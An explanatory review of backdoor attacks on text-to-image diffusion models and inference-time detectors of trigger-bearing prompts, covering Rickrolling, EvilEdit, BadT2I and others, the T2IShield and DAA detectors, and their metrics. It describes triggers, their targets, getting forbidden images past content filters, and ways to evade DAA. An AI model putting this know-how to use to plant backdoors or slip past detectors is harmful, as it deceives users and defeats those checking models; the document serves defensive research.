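# Detecting trigger-bearing prompts in text-to-image models at inference time

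## How a hidden trigger in a prompt changes the image

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Training one from scratch takes huge datasets and a great deal of computing power, so many people download a finished model from a sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai and use it unchanged. The uploader may have tampered with the model, for example by adding a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger can be a character, a word, a phrase or a way of building a sentence. The model produces pictures that match the prompt unless the trigger is present, in which case it produces what the attacker chose. Detecting trigger-bearing prompts at inference time means checking each prompt for a trigger before or during generation.

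Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) built the first backdoor of this kind in *Rickrolling the Artist*. In their example, a user downloads what looks like Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, from a web address that imitates the real one. When the user asks for boats on a lake, the model draws them correctly. But if a single Latin o in the prompt is replaced with a Cyrillic o, which looks the same on screen, the model produces an image of the singer Rick Astley instead.

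Few people would type a Cyrillic o by accident, but Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious tool that offers to improve prompts could insert one, or that a user could copy a poisoned prompt from the internet. An attacker can also type the trigger themselves to get forbidden pictures past a content filter, or choose a phrase so ordinary that users will write it themselves. Scanning for non-Latin letters would catch the Cyrillic o, but Struppek and colleagues expect that check to fail against emojis and acronyms, and it would miss the plain English words used in several later attacks.

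### From prompt to picture

Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, so this section describes its pipeline. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed dictionary. "I love diffusion" becomes four tokens: i, love, dif and fusion. The tokenizer also adds a marker at the start and end of the prompt. Two letters that both look like an o can have different character codes, so they produce different tokens even when a reader can't tell them apart on the screen.

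The text encoder then turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. An embedding depends on both the token and the surrounding text, so "cat" after "beautiful" gets different numbers from "cat" alone. The end marker's embedding summarizes the whole prompt. A trigger can therefore disturb the embeddings of harmless words in the same prompt.

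The image starts as random noise. At each denoising step, a denoising network (a UNet in older models, a diffusion transformer, or DiT, in newer ones) estimates the noise in the current state, and the program removes part of it. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, say there are usually 50 or 100 steps. To save computation, Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the result into pixels at the end.

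Text and picture meet in the cross-attention layers of the denoising network. Each layer computes queries Q from the emerging image, one row for each region, and keys K and values V from the prompt, one row for each token. The keys and values are simply the embeddings multiplied by learned weight matrices. The layer then calculates

M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

The product QKᵀ compares every region with every token and gives a high score where the two match. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector, keeps the scores from growing with d. Softmax then turns each region's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If one region has scaled scores of 2 for "boats", 1 for "lake" and 0 for "on", and we ignore the other tokens, the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The layer multiplies M by V, which blends the tokens' values in those proportions, and the blend influences what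 appears in that region.

A token's cross-attention map is its column of M laid out as a grid over the image. It shows how strongly each region of the image attends to that token. A 50-step run produces one map per token at each step. In an untampered model, the map for "boats" should have high values roughly where the boats are.

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) plotted attention maps for triggers in models they had backdoored. When the target was a patch in one corner, the trigger's attention was concentrated on that corner. When the target was to turn a dog into a cat, it was concentrated on the nose, whiskers and ears, which distinguish the two animals. When the target was a change of style, it spread over the whole image. Because a trigger acts through attention as any other word does, attention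 is a sensible place to look for it, but a well-made trigger may look much like any other word there.

There is also an amplifier in the system. At each step the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the program stretches the difference between them:

ε = ε(empty) + s · (ε(prompt) − ε(empty)), with s at least 1

This strengthens whatever the text contributes, a trigger's share included.

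### The attacks that detectors face

An attacker can interfere at several points along this route. Rickrolling, the attack with the Cyrillic o, changes only the text encoder. The altered encoder gives a trigger-bearing prompt nearly the same embedding as a hidden prompt chosen by the attacker, and the unmodified denoising network generates an image from that embedding. In one version, the hidden prompt replaces the user's prompt entirely, while in the other it adds an attribute, such as making the picture black and white, without changing the content. Traces of the original prompt sometimes survive the replacement, and some prompts needed more than one swapped letter. Struppek and colleagues fitted 32 backdoors into one encoder with only a slight loss in its accuracy on a standard image-recognition test.

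*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) leaves the text encoder unchanged and puts the backdoor in LoRA weights, a small set of extra parameters that people add to a model to customise it. Triggers such as "anonymous" and "mignneko" make the model produce one fixed target image, whatever else the prompt describes. Chou, Chen and Ho found that, with the encoder frozen, a trigger works only if it moves the prompt's embedding far enough. Otherwise the model cannot separate clean prompts from trigger-bearing ones and tends to produce the target for both. In their tests, "anonymous" worked well with long captions of celebrity faces but badly with captions of Pokémon, while "mignneko" worked with both.

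BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, retrains the denoising network rather than adding to it, and later work lists it as a full-parameter attack. Its usual trigger is a zero-width space, which is invisible on screen. Zhai and colleagues also tried the sentence "I love diffusion" as a trigger. At first, fragments of the sentence also set off the backdoor, which would have given it away. After they changed the training, only the full sentence at the start of the prompt set it off.

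*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changes only the matrices that produce keys and values in cross-attention, which make up 2.2% of the model's parameters, and the edit takes about a second. When the trigger is the phrase "beautiful cat" and the target is "gun", a request for a photo of a beautiful cat produces a picture with a gun in it, but "beautiful" and "cat" keep their normal meanings when they appear separately. Another model edited this way produces speed limit signs when asked for stop signs. Training a traffic-sign recogniser on those pictures would create a safety problem.

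Personalization backdoors exploit the methods people use to teach a model what their own dog or face looks like from a few photographs. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues made the phrase "beautiful car" generate an image of a Chow Chow. Some of these backdoors add a new entry to the tokenizer's dictionary and alter only the text-encoder side, while others reuse existing tokens and alter only the denoising network. Huang and colleagues found the new-entry kind more effective and harder to notice, because the model has no embedding for the trigger unless the exact trigger appears. Personalization backdoors can target a particular dog or politician, whereas BadT2I could target only a category.

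All of these triggers are explicit, meaning that a defender could in principle point to a character, word or phrase in the prompt. IBA, a later attack on the text encoder, uses an implicit trigger that lies in the structure of the sentence. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example pair of prompts that contain the same words in a different order. IBA's designers also trained it to leave fainter traces inside the model, with the detectors of the time in mind. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that ties the backdoor to a prompt's meaning, again by editing cross-attention.

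| Attack | Part altered | Kind of trigger | Clean prompt | Trigger-bearing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | Look-alike character | boats on a lake | the same, with a Cyrillic o |
| VillanDiffusion | Added LoRA weights | Word | a photography of a man | anonymous, a photography of a man |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | Invisible character or sentence | motorbike parks under a tree | the same, with a zero-width space in front |
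| EvilEdit | Key and value matrices in cross-attention | Phrase | a photo of dog sleeping | a photo of tq dog sleeping |
| Personalization | Text encoder or denoising network | Phrase | a photo of a car on a road | a photo of a beautiful car on a road |
| IBA | Text encoder | Sentence structure | The child drew on big paper at table | the same words, with "at table" moved to just after "child" |

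How well a detector works depends as much on the target, meaning the change the trigger makes to the image, as on the trigger itself. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, sorts targets into five types: a fixed image, a patch stamped on the image, an added object, a replaced object and a style. A fixed image replaces everything the user asked for. The other four can leave most of the picture intact, and the benchmark scores attacks on how well they preserve the rest of the prompt. Some detectors rely on trigger dominance, the idea that a trigger fixes the output whatever the rest of the prompt says, but that assumption is safe only for fixed images.

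Subtler changes to the image succeed less often. In the BadT2I experiments, the patch appeared in 88.5% to 98.8% of the images made from trigger-bearing prompts. Replacing an object worked in 65.8% to 73% of cases, and changing the style worked in 60.1% to 75.7%.

### What the defender has to work with

Zhai and colleagues describe a defender who has deployed a model from an untrusted third party and has little computing power. The defender doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor or what the trigger or target might be, but can inspect the model's internals and has a small set of prompts known to be clean. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes similar assumptions and also lets the defender patch the model. A detector with access to the internals is called white-box, while a black-box detector has only prompts and images, like someone using a model through an online service.

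The defender can block each prompt, rewrite it or pass it through. Blocking a clean prompt annoys the user, while passing a trigger-bearing one lets the model generate the attacker's image. Swapping a few words may break the trigger without anyone having to identify it, but it may also change the picture the user wanted.

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why backdoors are hard to prevent or remove. Preventing a backdoor during training requires control over the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model does not have. Repairing the model afterwards usually means first finding the trigger among every string of text that might be one, and the repair can make ordinary images worse. Backdoors can also persist through further training. BadT2I's patch survived 10,000 steps of ordinary further training, and EvilEdit still succeeded up to 90% of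 the time after 1,500. Checking prompts avoids these difficulties because it leaves the model unchanged, but the backdoor remains and every prompt requires extra computation for the check.

Prompt checking and model repair can overlap. T2IShield flags suspicious prompts, locates the trigger inside them, and then edits the model so the trigger no longer works. Lin and colleagues classify it as model repair and Li and colleagues as prompt checking. Both classifications are reasonable, since it does both.

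Some detectors score almost perfectly on backdoors triggered by a pattern in the random noise from which the picture starts, but those scores do not carry over to triggers in prompts. The early noise-triggered backdoors targeted models that take no prompt at all. DisDet, by Sui and colleagues, compares the starting noise with the normal bell-curve distribution and catches almost every noise trigger. In *TERD*, Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) reconstruct the noise trigger and use it to tell clean inputs from tampered ones, with no errors in either direction on their test sets. A trigger in the prompt, such as a Cyrillic o, does not change the starting noise, so a detector that inspects only the noise cannot find it, as Wang and colleagues point out in the T2IShield paper.

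### How to read a detector's scores

Most detectors give each prompt a suspicion score and flag the prompt when its score crosses a threshold. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 prompts, 100 of which contain a trigger.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger-bearing prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the detector classified correctly, here 80 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 93.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that never flagged a prompt would score 90%. Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of trigger-bearing prompts that the detector flagged, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean prompts that it flagged, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contained a trigger, here 80 out of 125, or 64%.

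F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here it is about 71%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector that flags almost nothing cannot get a high F1.

Precision, and therefore F1, depends on the share of prompts that contain triggers. Given 900 clean and 900 trigger-bearing prompts, a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate raises 720 correct alarms and 45 false ones, for a precision of 94%. With a smaller share of trigger-bearing prompts, the same detector would have lower precision. Researchers often use equal numbers of each kind (T2IShield set its threshold on 3,000 of each), but real traffic is unlikely to be so evenly split.

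All of these figures also depend on the threshold, but AUROC (some papers write AUC) does not. It is the chance that a random trigger-bearing prompt scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. If three trigger-bearing prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one trigger-bearing and one clean prompt. The trigger-bearing prompt scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 83%.

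A detector with a good AUROC can still make poor decisions, because someone has to choose its threshold without having seen the attack. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues reports that the best earlier results, averaged over five attacks, were an AUROC of 79.99% but an F1 of only 41.52%.

Attack success rate is the share of trigger-bearing prompts that yield the attacker's target. It measures the attack rather than the detector, but it complicates detection because a prompt counts as trigger-bearing even if the backdoor doesn't fire. With BadT2I's object swap, more than a quarter of such prompts produced no swap, and a detector that relies on visible effects could miss those prompts without allowing any harm.

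## Attention maps that become alike

T2IShield (Wang and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first detectors for trigger-bearing prompts in text-to-image models. It looks for a pattern in the cross-attention maps, so it needs no list of suspicious characters or words. The idea came from comparing the maps for "blonde man with glasses near beach" with and without a trigger. Without one, each word's map has its own shape and follows the thing the word names. Wang and colleagues then added a look-alike character that served as a Rickrolling trigger and, in another model, "latte", a VillanDiffusion trigger. In both cases, the maps for all the words took on much the same shape. They call this the Assimilation Phenomenon because the other words' maps come to resemble the trigger's.

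In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), who were working on the problem at about the same time, drew their own attention maps for the same two attacks and saw the same pattern.

### Why the maps converge

In these experiments the trigger replaces everything the user asked for. For a prompt about a man on a beach to produce a picture of a cat, the words "man", "glasses" and "beach" must have almost no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trigger therefore has to suppress the representations of the other words. In a similar explanation from Xu, Zhong and colleagues in *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*, the attack ties the trigger so tightly to one target image that the trigger dominates the rest of the prompt.

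This is an intuition and not a proof, but it fits the attention formula. A word's map depends on its key and on the emerging image. Rickrolling's altered encoder changes the keys of every word in the prompt, including the harmless ones. VillanDiffusion does not alter the encoder, but the image still changes. Once a cat is forming, there is no shoreline for "beach" to match, so nothing specific to "beach" shapes its map.

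Prompt length may also matter. In a 2025 follow-up, Wang and colleagues found that their newer detector worked better on longer Rickrolling prompts and was almost perfect above 60 tokens. They speculate that in a longer prompt the trigger must influence the other tokens more strongly, which makes the anomaly easier to find.

Assimilation is more complete with Rickrolling than with VillanDiffusion. Rickrolling triggers make the other maps match in both shape and strength. With VillanDiffusion the shapes match, but some tokens still get much more attention than others, so the maps look more like those of a clean prompt.

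### The distance test

T2IShield has two separate tests for assimilation. The simpler one, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation, measures how far the maps lie from their own average. The model first generates the image in 50 denoising steps. For each token, the detector averages the 50 maps into one. It then averages those maps across all the tokens and calculates

F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the averaged map of token i, and M̄ is the average of all the tokens' maps. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which measures the distance between two maps as the square root of the sum of their squared cell-by-cell differences. A low F means the maps are alike. The detector flags any prompt with F below 2.5.

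The table works this out for two invented prompts, each with three tokens and maps of only 2×2 cells.

| Prompt | Token | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | man | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| | glasses | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| | beach | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.73 |
| | *average* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | **F = 0.73** |
| Trigger-bearing | man | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
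| | latte | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| | beach | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| | *average* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | **F = 0.09** |

In the clean prompt, the map for "man" differs from the average by 0.6, −0.3, −0.3 and 0. The squares add up to 0.54, and the square root of that is 0.73. In the trigger-bearing prompt, all three maps have higher values in the top half of the picture, and F is about an eighth as large. Real maps have many more cells (16×16 in the 2025 follow-up) and give larger distances, so the threshold of 2.5 doesn't apply to this toy example.

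Wang and colleagues chose their threshold by calculating F for 3,000 clean and 3,000 trigger-bearing prompts. The clean prompts came from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, and the researchers made the others by inserting triggers into such prompts. The trigger-bearing scores formed two humps, with Rickrolling at the low end and VillanDiffusion closer to the clean prompts. They overlapped considerably with the clean scores, so no threshold could separate the two groups completely.

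### The covariance test

The distance test is less reliable when maps share a shape but differ in strength. Suppose "latte" has the value 0.6 in both top cells, "man" has 0.2 and "beach" has 0.1, with zeros in the bottom cells. The three maps have the same shape, but F is 0.28, three times its value in the trigger-bearing prompt above. VillanDiffusion produces maps that differ in this way.

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, so it detects the shared shape. In the example just given, a token with a high value at the top left also has a high value at the top right, and the covariance of those two cells is +0.07. In the clean prompt from the table, "man" has a high value only at the top left and "glasses" only at the top right, and the covariance is −0.135. A covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of cells, so it records which cells change together. F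 loses this information because it only adds up how much the maps differ.

The second test, Covariance Discriminant Analysis, starts from the same time-averaged maps and flattens each one into a row of numbers (256 for a 16×16 map), most of which are close to zero. It then compresses each row to k = 20 values using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the combinations of numbers that vary most. Wang and colleagues tried several values of k and got the best results with 20. They reason that a larger k lets in noise and a smaller one loses useful detail.

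The detector next calculates the covariance matrix of the compressed maps:

C = (1/(L − 1)) · Σᵢ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)ᵀ

where Sᵢ is the column of 20 values for token i and S̄ is the average column. The result is a 20×20 table whatever the length of the prompt, which makes it possible to compare long prompts with short ones.

Covariance matrices are awkward to feed into a simple classifier. A variance can't be negative, for instance, so a straight line drawn through the space of these matrices soon leaves it. Mathematicians treat that space as a curved surface, a Riemannian manifold. The matrix logarithm flattens it out. The detector writes C as UΣUᵀ, where U holds a set of perpendicular directions and Σ holds the variance along each of them, and replaces every variance with its logarithm:

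log C = U · log(Σ) · Uᵀ

A logarithm can be any number, positive or negative, so ordinary straight-line methods now work. Variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 become equally spaced, so the classifier responds to ratios between variances. (L maps can give at most L − 1 variances above zero, and zero has no logarithm, so a short prompt needs a small correction at this point.)

Linear discriminant analysis then combines the entries of log C into a single score, which is a weighted sum. It learns the weights from labelled clean and trigger-bearing examples, choosing those that put the two groups as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group. On the 6,000 fitting prompts, the two groups overlapped much less than they had with F, and the scores for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion merged into one hump.

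### How well the two tests worked

Wang and colleagues trained eight backdoors with each of the two attacks, all in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used eight of the sixteen triggers for fitting and the other eight for testing, so the tests had to find triggers and targets that had played no part in the fitting. The test set contained another 3,000 clean and 3,000 trigger-bearing prompts. Wang and colleagues report these averages:

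| Test | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Distance | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| Covariance | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Covariance | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

The distance test caught nearly every trigger, but about one in three of the prompts it flagged in the VillanDiffusion trials was clean. The covariance test cut that to one in five with almost no loss of recall, which fits its ability to recognise a shared shape at different strengths. On Rickrolling, the covariance test missed about 14% of the trigger-bearing prompts, compared with 2% for the distance test. For one look-alike character, it missed 22%.

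Averaged over both attacks, the covariance test has a slightly higher F1 than the distance test (88.9% against 86.5%). The distance test works better against Rickrolling and the covariance test against VillanDiffusion, but the defender in this setting doesn't know which attack to expect.

Both halves of the data also came from the same two attacks. To see how much this helped, Wang and colleagues fitted each test on one attack and tried it on the other. When fitted on VillanDiffusion alone, the distance test still reached an F1 of 94.7% on Rickrolling, while the covariance test fell to 79.7% and caught only 67.6% of the triggers. When fitted on Rickrolling and tried on VillanDiffusion, the tests had similar F1 scores, 77.5% for distance and 79.0% for covariance. Wang and colleagues call this generalization promising, which is true of the distance test. But both attacks, as used here, replace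 the whole picture, so these results are weak evidence about how well the tests detect backdoors that leave some of the picture intact.

Even the distance test needs some advance knowledge, since its threshold came from scores for both clean and trigger-bearing prompts. A defender who has only clean prompts would have to reuse that threshold or create trigger-bearing examples by planting a known kind of backdoor in a model.

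### Finding the trigger by halving the prompt

Once T2IShield has flagged a prompt, it searches for the trigger by cutting the prompt in half. It generates a new image from the first half and compares it with the image from the full prompt. If the two are similar enough, it treats the first half as containing the trigger and cuts that half in two. If they aren't, it tries the second half. It continues until a single token is left. If neither half gives a similar image, it reports no trigger and treats the flag as a false alarm.

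If each word is one token and "latte" makes the model draw a cat, the search shortens the prompt "latte blonde man with glasses near the beach" to "latte blonde man with", then "latte blonde", then "latte". All three still produce the cat, so the search finds the trigger after three extra images. If "latte" were at the end of the prompt, the search would need six, because the first half would never produce the cat. Wang and colleagues note that the search could detect triggers on its own but is too slow for that, so they run it only on prompts that one of the tests has flagged.

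The same procedure can clear a prompt that has no trigger. Half of "blonde man with glasses near the beach" usually produces a noticeably different image from the full prompt. Some clean prompts won't be cleared, because their subject comes early and the remaining words add details that barely change the image.

Wang and colleagues tried two models for comparing images, CLIP and DINOv2, which both turn pictures into lists of numbers. CLIP did better at every threshold they tested. With a similarity threshold of 0.85, the search reached an F1 of 86.4% on 1,000 trigger-bearing and 1,000 clean prompts.

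A defender who knows the trigger can disable it. Wang and colleagues used a model-editing method called Refact to make the text encoder treat each trigger like an empty prompt. Across 16 triggers, the average attack success rate dropped from 97% to 1%, and the images were close to those from the matching clean prompts. UCE, a method that edits cross-attention instead, reduced the success rate only to 20% and damaged the images. Wang and colleagues think Refact worked better because most triggers are meaningless tokens, which are easier to represent in the text encoder than in cross-attention. Both methods depend on the search finding the right token.

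The search assumes that whichever half contains the trigger will still produce the target, and that the result will look like the original image. This holds for these two attacks, but a trigger made of several words can break the first part of the assumption. For instance, a cut between "beautiful" and "cat" disables EvilEdit's backdoor. Even if earlier cuts miss the phrase, the search eventually splits it, because it stops only at one token. The stopping length is adjustable, but choosing it well requires knowing how long the trigger is.

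The second part fails when the target is only part of the image. If a trigger replaces a cat with a zebra in a street scene, half the prompt may still produce a zebra but not the street. The images then look different, and the search may dismiss a real trigger as a false alarm.

When Xu and colleagues ran the search on four attacks, its F1 was 79.09% for Rickrolling and 91.05% for VillanDiffusion, but 9.40% for personalization backdoors and zero for EvilEdit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, report much better results. The search recovered every token of the trigger in 81.3% of prompts with multi-token triggers and 73.8% of prompts with whole-sentence triggers. They used different attacks, which may account for part of the gap. But a search that stops at one token can't return a whole phrase, so they presumably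 changed the stopping length or modified the search in some other way. Xu and colleagues' failures are more consistent with the published procedure.

### Backdoors that change one object or patch

The tests have the same weakness as the search. Assimilation is plausible when a trigger must override the whole prompt, but many backdoors leave most of the prompt's effect intact. *BlackMirror* (2026) gives the example of "[V] dog sleeps on a bed near the window", where the trigger "[V]" makes the model draw a cat instead of a dog. The attacker has no reason to change the bed or the window. If the model still draws them, the maps for "bed" and "window" can keep different shapes, because each word still has its own region of the image to match.

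Xu and colleagues looked for assimilation in EvilEdit and personalization backdoors and did not find it. In their EvilEdit example, "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, but the zebra still walks among people, as the prompt requested. The maps resemble those of a clean prompt, except that the trigger's map follows the zebra. The average distance between maps across all tokens should therefore stay about the same as usual. The covariance test has little more to detect, because the maps share no new shape.

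Chew and colleagues also found no assimilation when "beautiful car" produced a Chow Chow. They plotted the text embeddings and found that the attack had moved "beautiful car" away from phrases such as "beautiful automobile" and next to "chow chow". The rest of the model can then process the trigger much as it would the name of a dog breed, without suppressing any other word. An attack can therefore make its target the main subject of the picture without causing the assimilation that T2IShield detects.

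A patch trigger should be even harder to detect this way. In Zhai and colleagues' maps, its attention stays in one corner, which leaves the rest of the image to the other words. The version of Rickrolling that only turns a picture black and white should pose the same difficulty, since the model must still draw whatever the user described.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their 2025 follow-up, where the distance test has an F1 of 7.75% on EvilEdit. Their next detector still uses attention maps, but it measures how the maps change from one denoising step to the next instead of averaging them across steps.

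## Abnormal change across the denoising steps

T2IShield averages over the denoising steps, so it loses the order in which changes occur. In a 2025 follow-up, Wang and colleagues presented Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), which examines the process step by step and focuses on the end marker, which summarizes the whole prompt.

In the early steps, the end marker's map changes faster than the other tokens' maps do on average if the prompt is clean, and more slowly if it contains a trigger. Wang and colleagues found this by comparing 1,500 clean prompts with 1,500 that contained Rickrolling triggers. They suggest that attention normally starts on the end marker, which summarizes the prompt, then moves to the words that matter for the picture, and that a backdoor delays this move by forcing the model into a fixed pattern. They don't test this explanation directly, but the end marker does seem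 special. When they calculated the same scores from the start marker, or from all the tokens together, the average AUROC fell from about 87% to between 64% and 68%.

### DAA-I: comparing rates of change

The simpler version of the detector, DAA-I, treats each token's map as independent of the others. It measures a map's change between two steps with the Frobenius norm, the same distance that T2IShield uses to compare maps:

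Δᵢ(j) = ‖Mᵢ at step j+1 − Mᵢ at step j‖

It then subtracts the other tokens' average change from the end marker's change, and adds up the results over a few early steps:

DAA-I = Σⱼ (Δ_end(j) − average of Δᵢ(j) over the other tokens), for j = t, …, t + s

Wang and colleagues chose a starting step of t = 3 and a span of s = 2. Suppose the end marker has a 2×2 map whose cells go from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Two cells change by 0.1, so the distance is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. This is the first entry in the table, and the other entries are also invented.

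| Prompt | Change in map | Step 3 to 4 | Step 4 to 5 | Step 5 to 6 | DAA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | End marker | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 | |
| | Average of other tokens | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | |
| | *Difference* | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | **0.09** |
| Trigger-bearing | End marker | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | |
| | Average of other tokens | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | |
| | *Difference* | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | **−0.05** |

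DAA-I flags a prompt if its score is at or below a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.00048. Because this is so close to zero, DAA-I in effect flags any prompt whose end marker changed no faster than the average token. DAA-I needs only the first few denoising steps, so it can stop a suspicious prompt long before the image is finished.

### DAA-S: linking the maps

The maps depend on one another because each region's attention shares add up to 1. If "beach" gains attention in a region, other tokens must lose some there. The second version, DAA-S, is meant to account for this dependence.

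At each step, DAA-S treats the tokens as points in a network and gives each pair a link Wᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. The two tokens with the most similar maps get a link of 1, and the two with the least similar maps get 0. Each token also has a single number, its state xᵢ, which changes over time according to a differential equation:

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵢ + c · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The first term makes each state shrink toward zero, because γ is −1 for ordinary tokens and −10 for the end marker. The second term pulls a token's state toward the states of tokens with similar maps, and c, which Wang and colleagues set to 1, controls the strength of the pull. A standard numerical solver calculates the states step by step. The final score has the same form as DAA-I but uses changes in the states instead of the maps. It starts at t = 1 with a span of s = 5, and the threshold is 0.0015.

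Wang and colleagues prove that this system is stable, meaning that the states always settle down. A short version of the argument looks at V, the sum of the squared states. When the links are symmetrical, as they are here, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = 2 Σᵢ γᵢxᵢ² − 2c Σ Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of tokens. The first term is negative unless every state is already zero, and the second term can never be positive. V therefore keeps falling and the states approach zero.

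The proof shows that the states stay bounded, which is useful to know before running a solver. But it relies only on the signs of γ, c and the links, which the designers fixed in advance, so it holds for both clean and trigger-bearing prompts. Because it concerns the added equation, not the image model, and can't show that a trigger changes the score, evidence that DAA-S works as a detector has to come from experiments.

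In one of those experiments, performance depended heavily on the choice of steps. On the fitting data, DAA-S had an F1 of about 83% when it started at step 1 with a span of 5, but below 1% when it started at step 3 with a span of 3 or more. DAA-I was less sensitive, although its F1 fell to 42% for one combination of start and span.

### How well DAA worked

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on five attacks in Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each attack, they trained six backdoors with different triggers, used four to choose the steps and the threshold, and kept two for testing, so the test covered new triggers but not new attacks. They made the clean prompts by removing the triggers from the trigger-bearing ones. This is a good precaution because it prevents a detector from scoring well just because the two groups describe different subjects.

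They also removed failed attacks. A trigger-bearing prompt stayed in the data only if CLIP and BLIP, two models that compare images with text, both scored the generated image as closer to the attacker's target than to the prompt. That left a total of 6,500 trigger-bearing prompts and 6,500 clean ones for fitting and testing. The filter makes sense if the aim is to stop harmful images, but it probably makes the test easier, because a trigger that fails may leave a weaker trace.

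| Attack | DAA-I F1 | DAA-I AUROC | DAA-S F1 | DAA-S AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.72% | 98.14% | 98.96% | 99.80% |
| VillanDiffusion | 95.16% | 99.20% | 96.51% | 99.49% |
| EvilEdit | 75.26% | 78.07% | 74.82% | 80.19% |
| IBA | 56.69% | 95.11% | 66.67% | 97.54% |
| BadT2I | 50.00% | 60.35% | 60.47% | 61.26% |
| *Average* | 74.57% | 86.17% | 79.49% | 87.67% |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. When half the prompts contain triggers, a detector that flags every prompt has an F1 of 66.7%. DAA-S did no better than that on IBA and worse on BadT2I.

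The two failures have different causes. On IBA, the scores separate clean and trigger-bearing prompts almost completely (AUROC 97.54%), but the single threshold used for all five attacks is in the wrong place for this one. On BadT2I, the scores overlap, so no threshold would work well. In these tests, BadT2I swapped similar objects, such as a zebra for a tiger or a bike for a motorbike. Most of the prompt keeps its usual effect, and the end marker may also behave almost as usual.

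When Wang and colleagues compared maps with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, the AUROC of DAA-S rose to 71% on BadT2I but fell to 83% on IBA. They kept the Frobenius norm, which had the better average. They also seem to have chosen c and the end marker's γ by looking at the test results, since the scores in those comparisons match the main results exactly. This probably gave them only a small advantage, because the other values they tried kept the average AUROC between about 85% and 87.5%.

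To test how much DAA depends on having seen an attack before, the researchers fitted it on one attack at a time and measured its AUROC on all five. DAA-S did best when fitted on Rickrolling or VillanDiffusion, averaging 90.26% and 90.27%, both higher than its average when fitted on all five attacks. When fitted on any of the other three, it did worse than DAA-I, whose results hardly depended on which attack was used for fitting. DAA-I did poorly on BadT2I every time.

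This is good evidence that the slow end marker is not specific to one attack. AUROC ignores the threshold, so the result doesn't show whether a threshold carries over to a new attack. Fitting DAA means choosing t, s and a threshold. This experiment tests only the choice of steps, and the IBA results suggest that the threshold is harder to choose.

An attacker who knows about DAA could also try to avoid altering the end marker. Wang and colleagues tested this by leaving the end marker's embedding out of the calculation that EvilEdit uses to edit the model. The AUROC of DAA-S fell only from 85.95% to 82.83%, while the attack success rate fell from 80% to 56%. This simple evasion therefore weakened the attack more than the detection. An attacker who trains the backdoor could penalise a low DAA score directly during training, which might work better.

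### Jumps in the predicted noise

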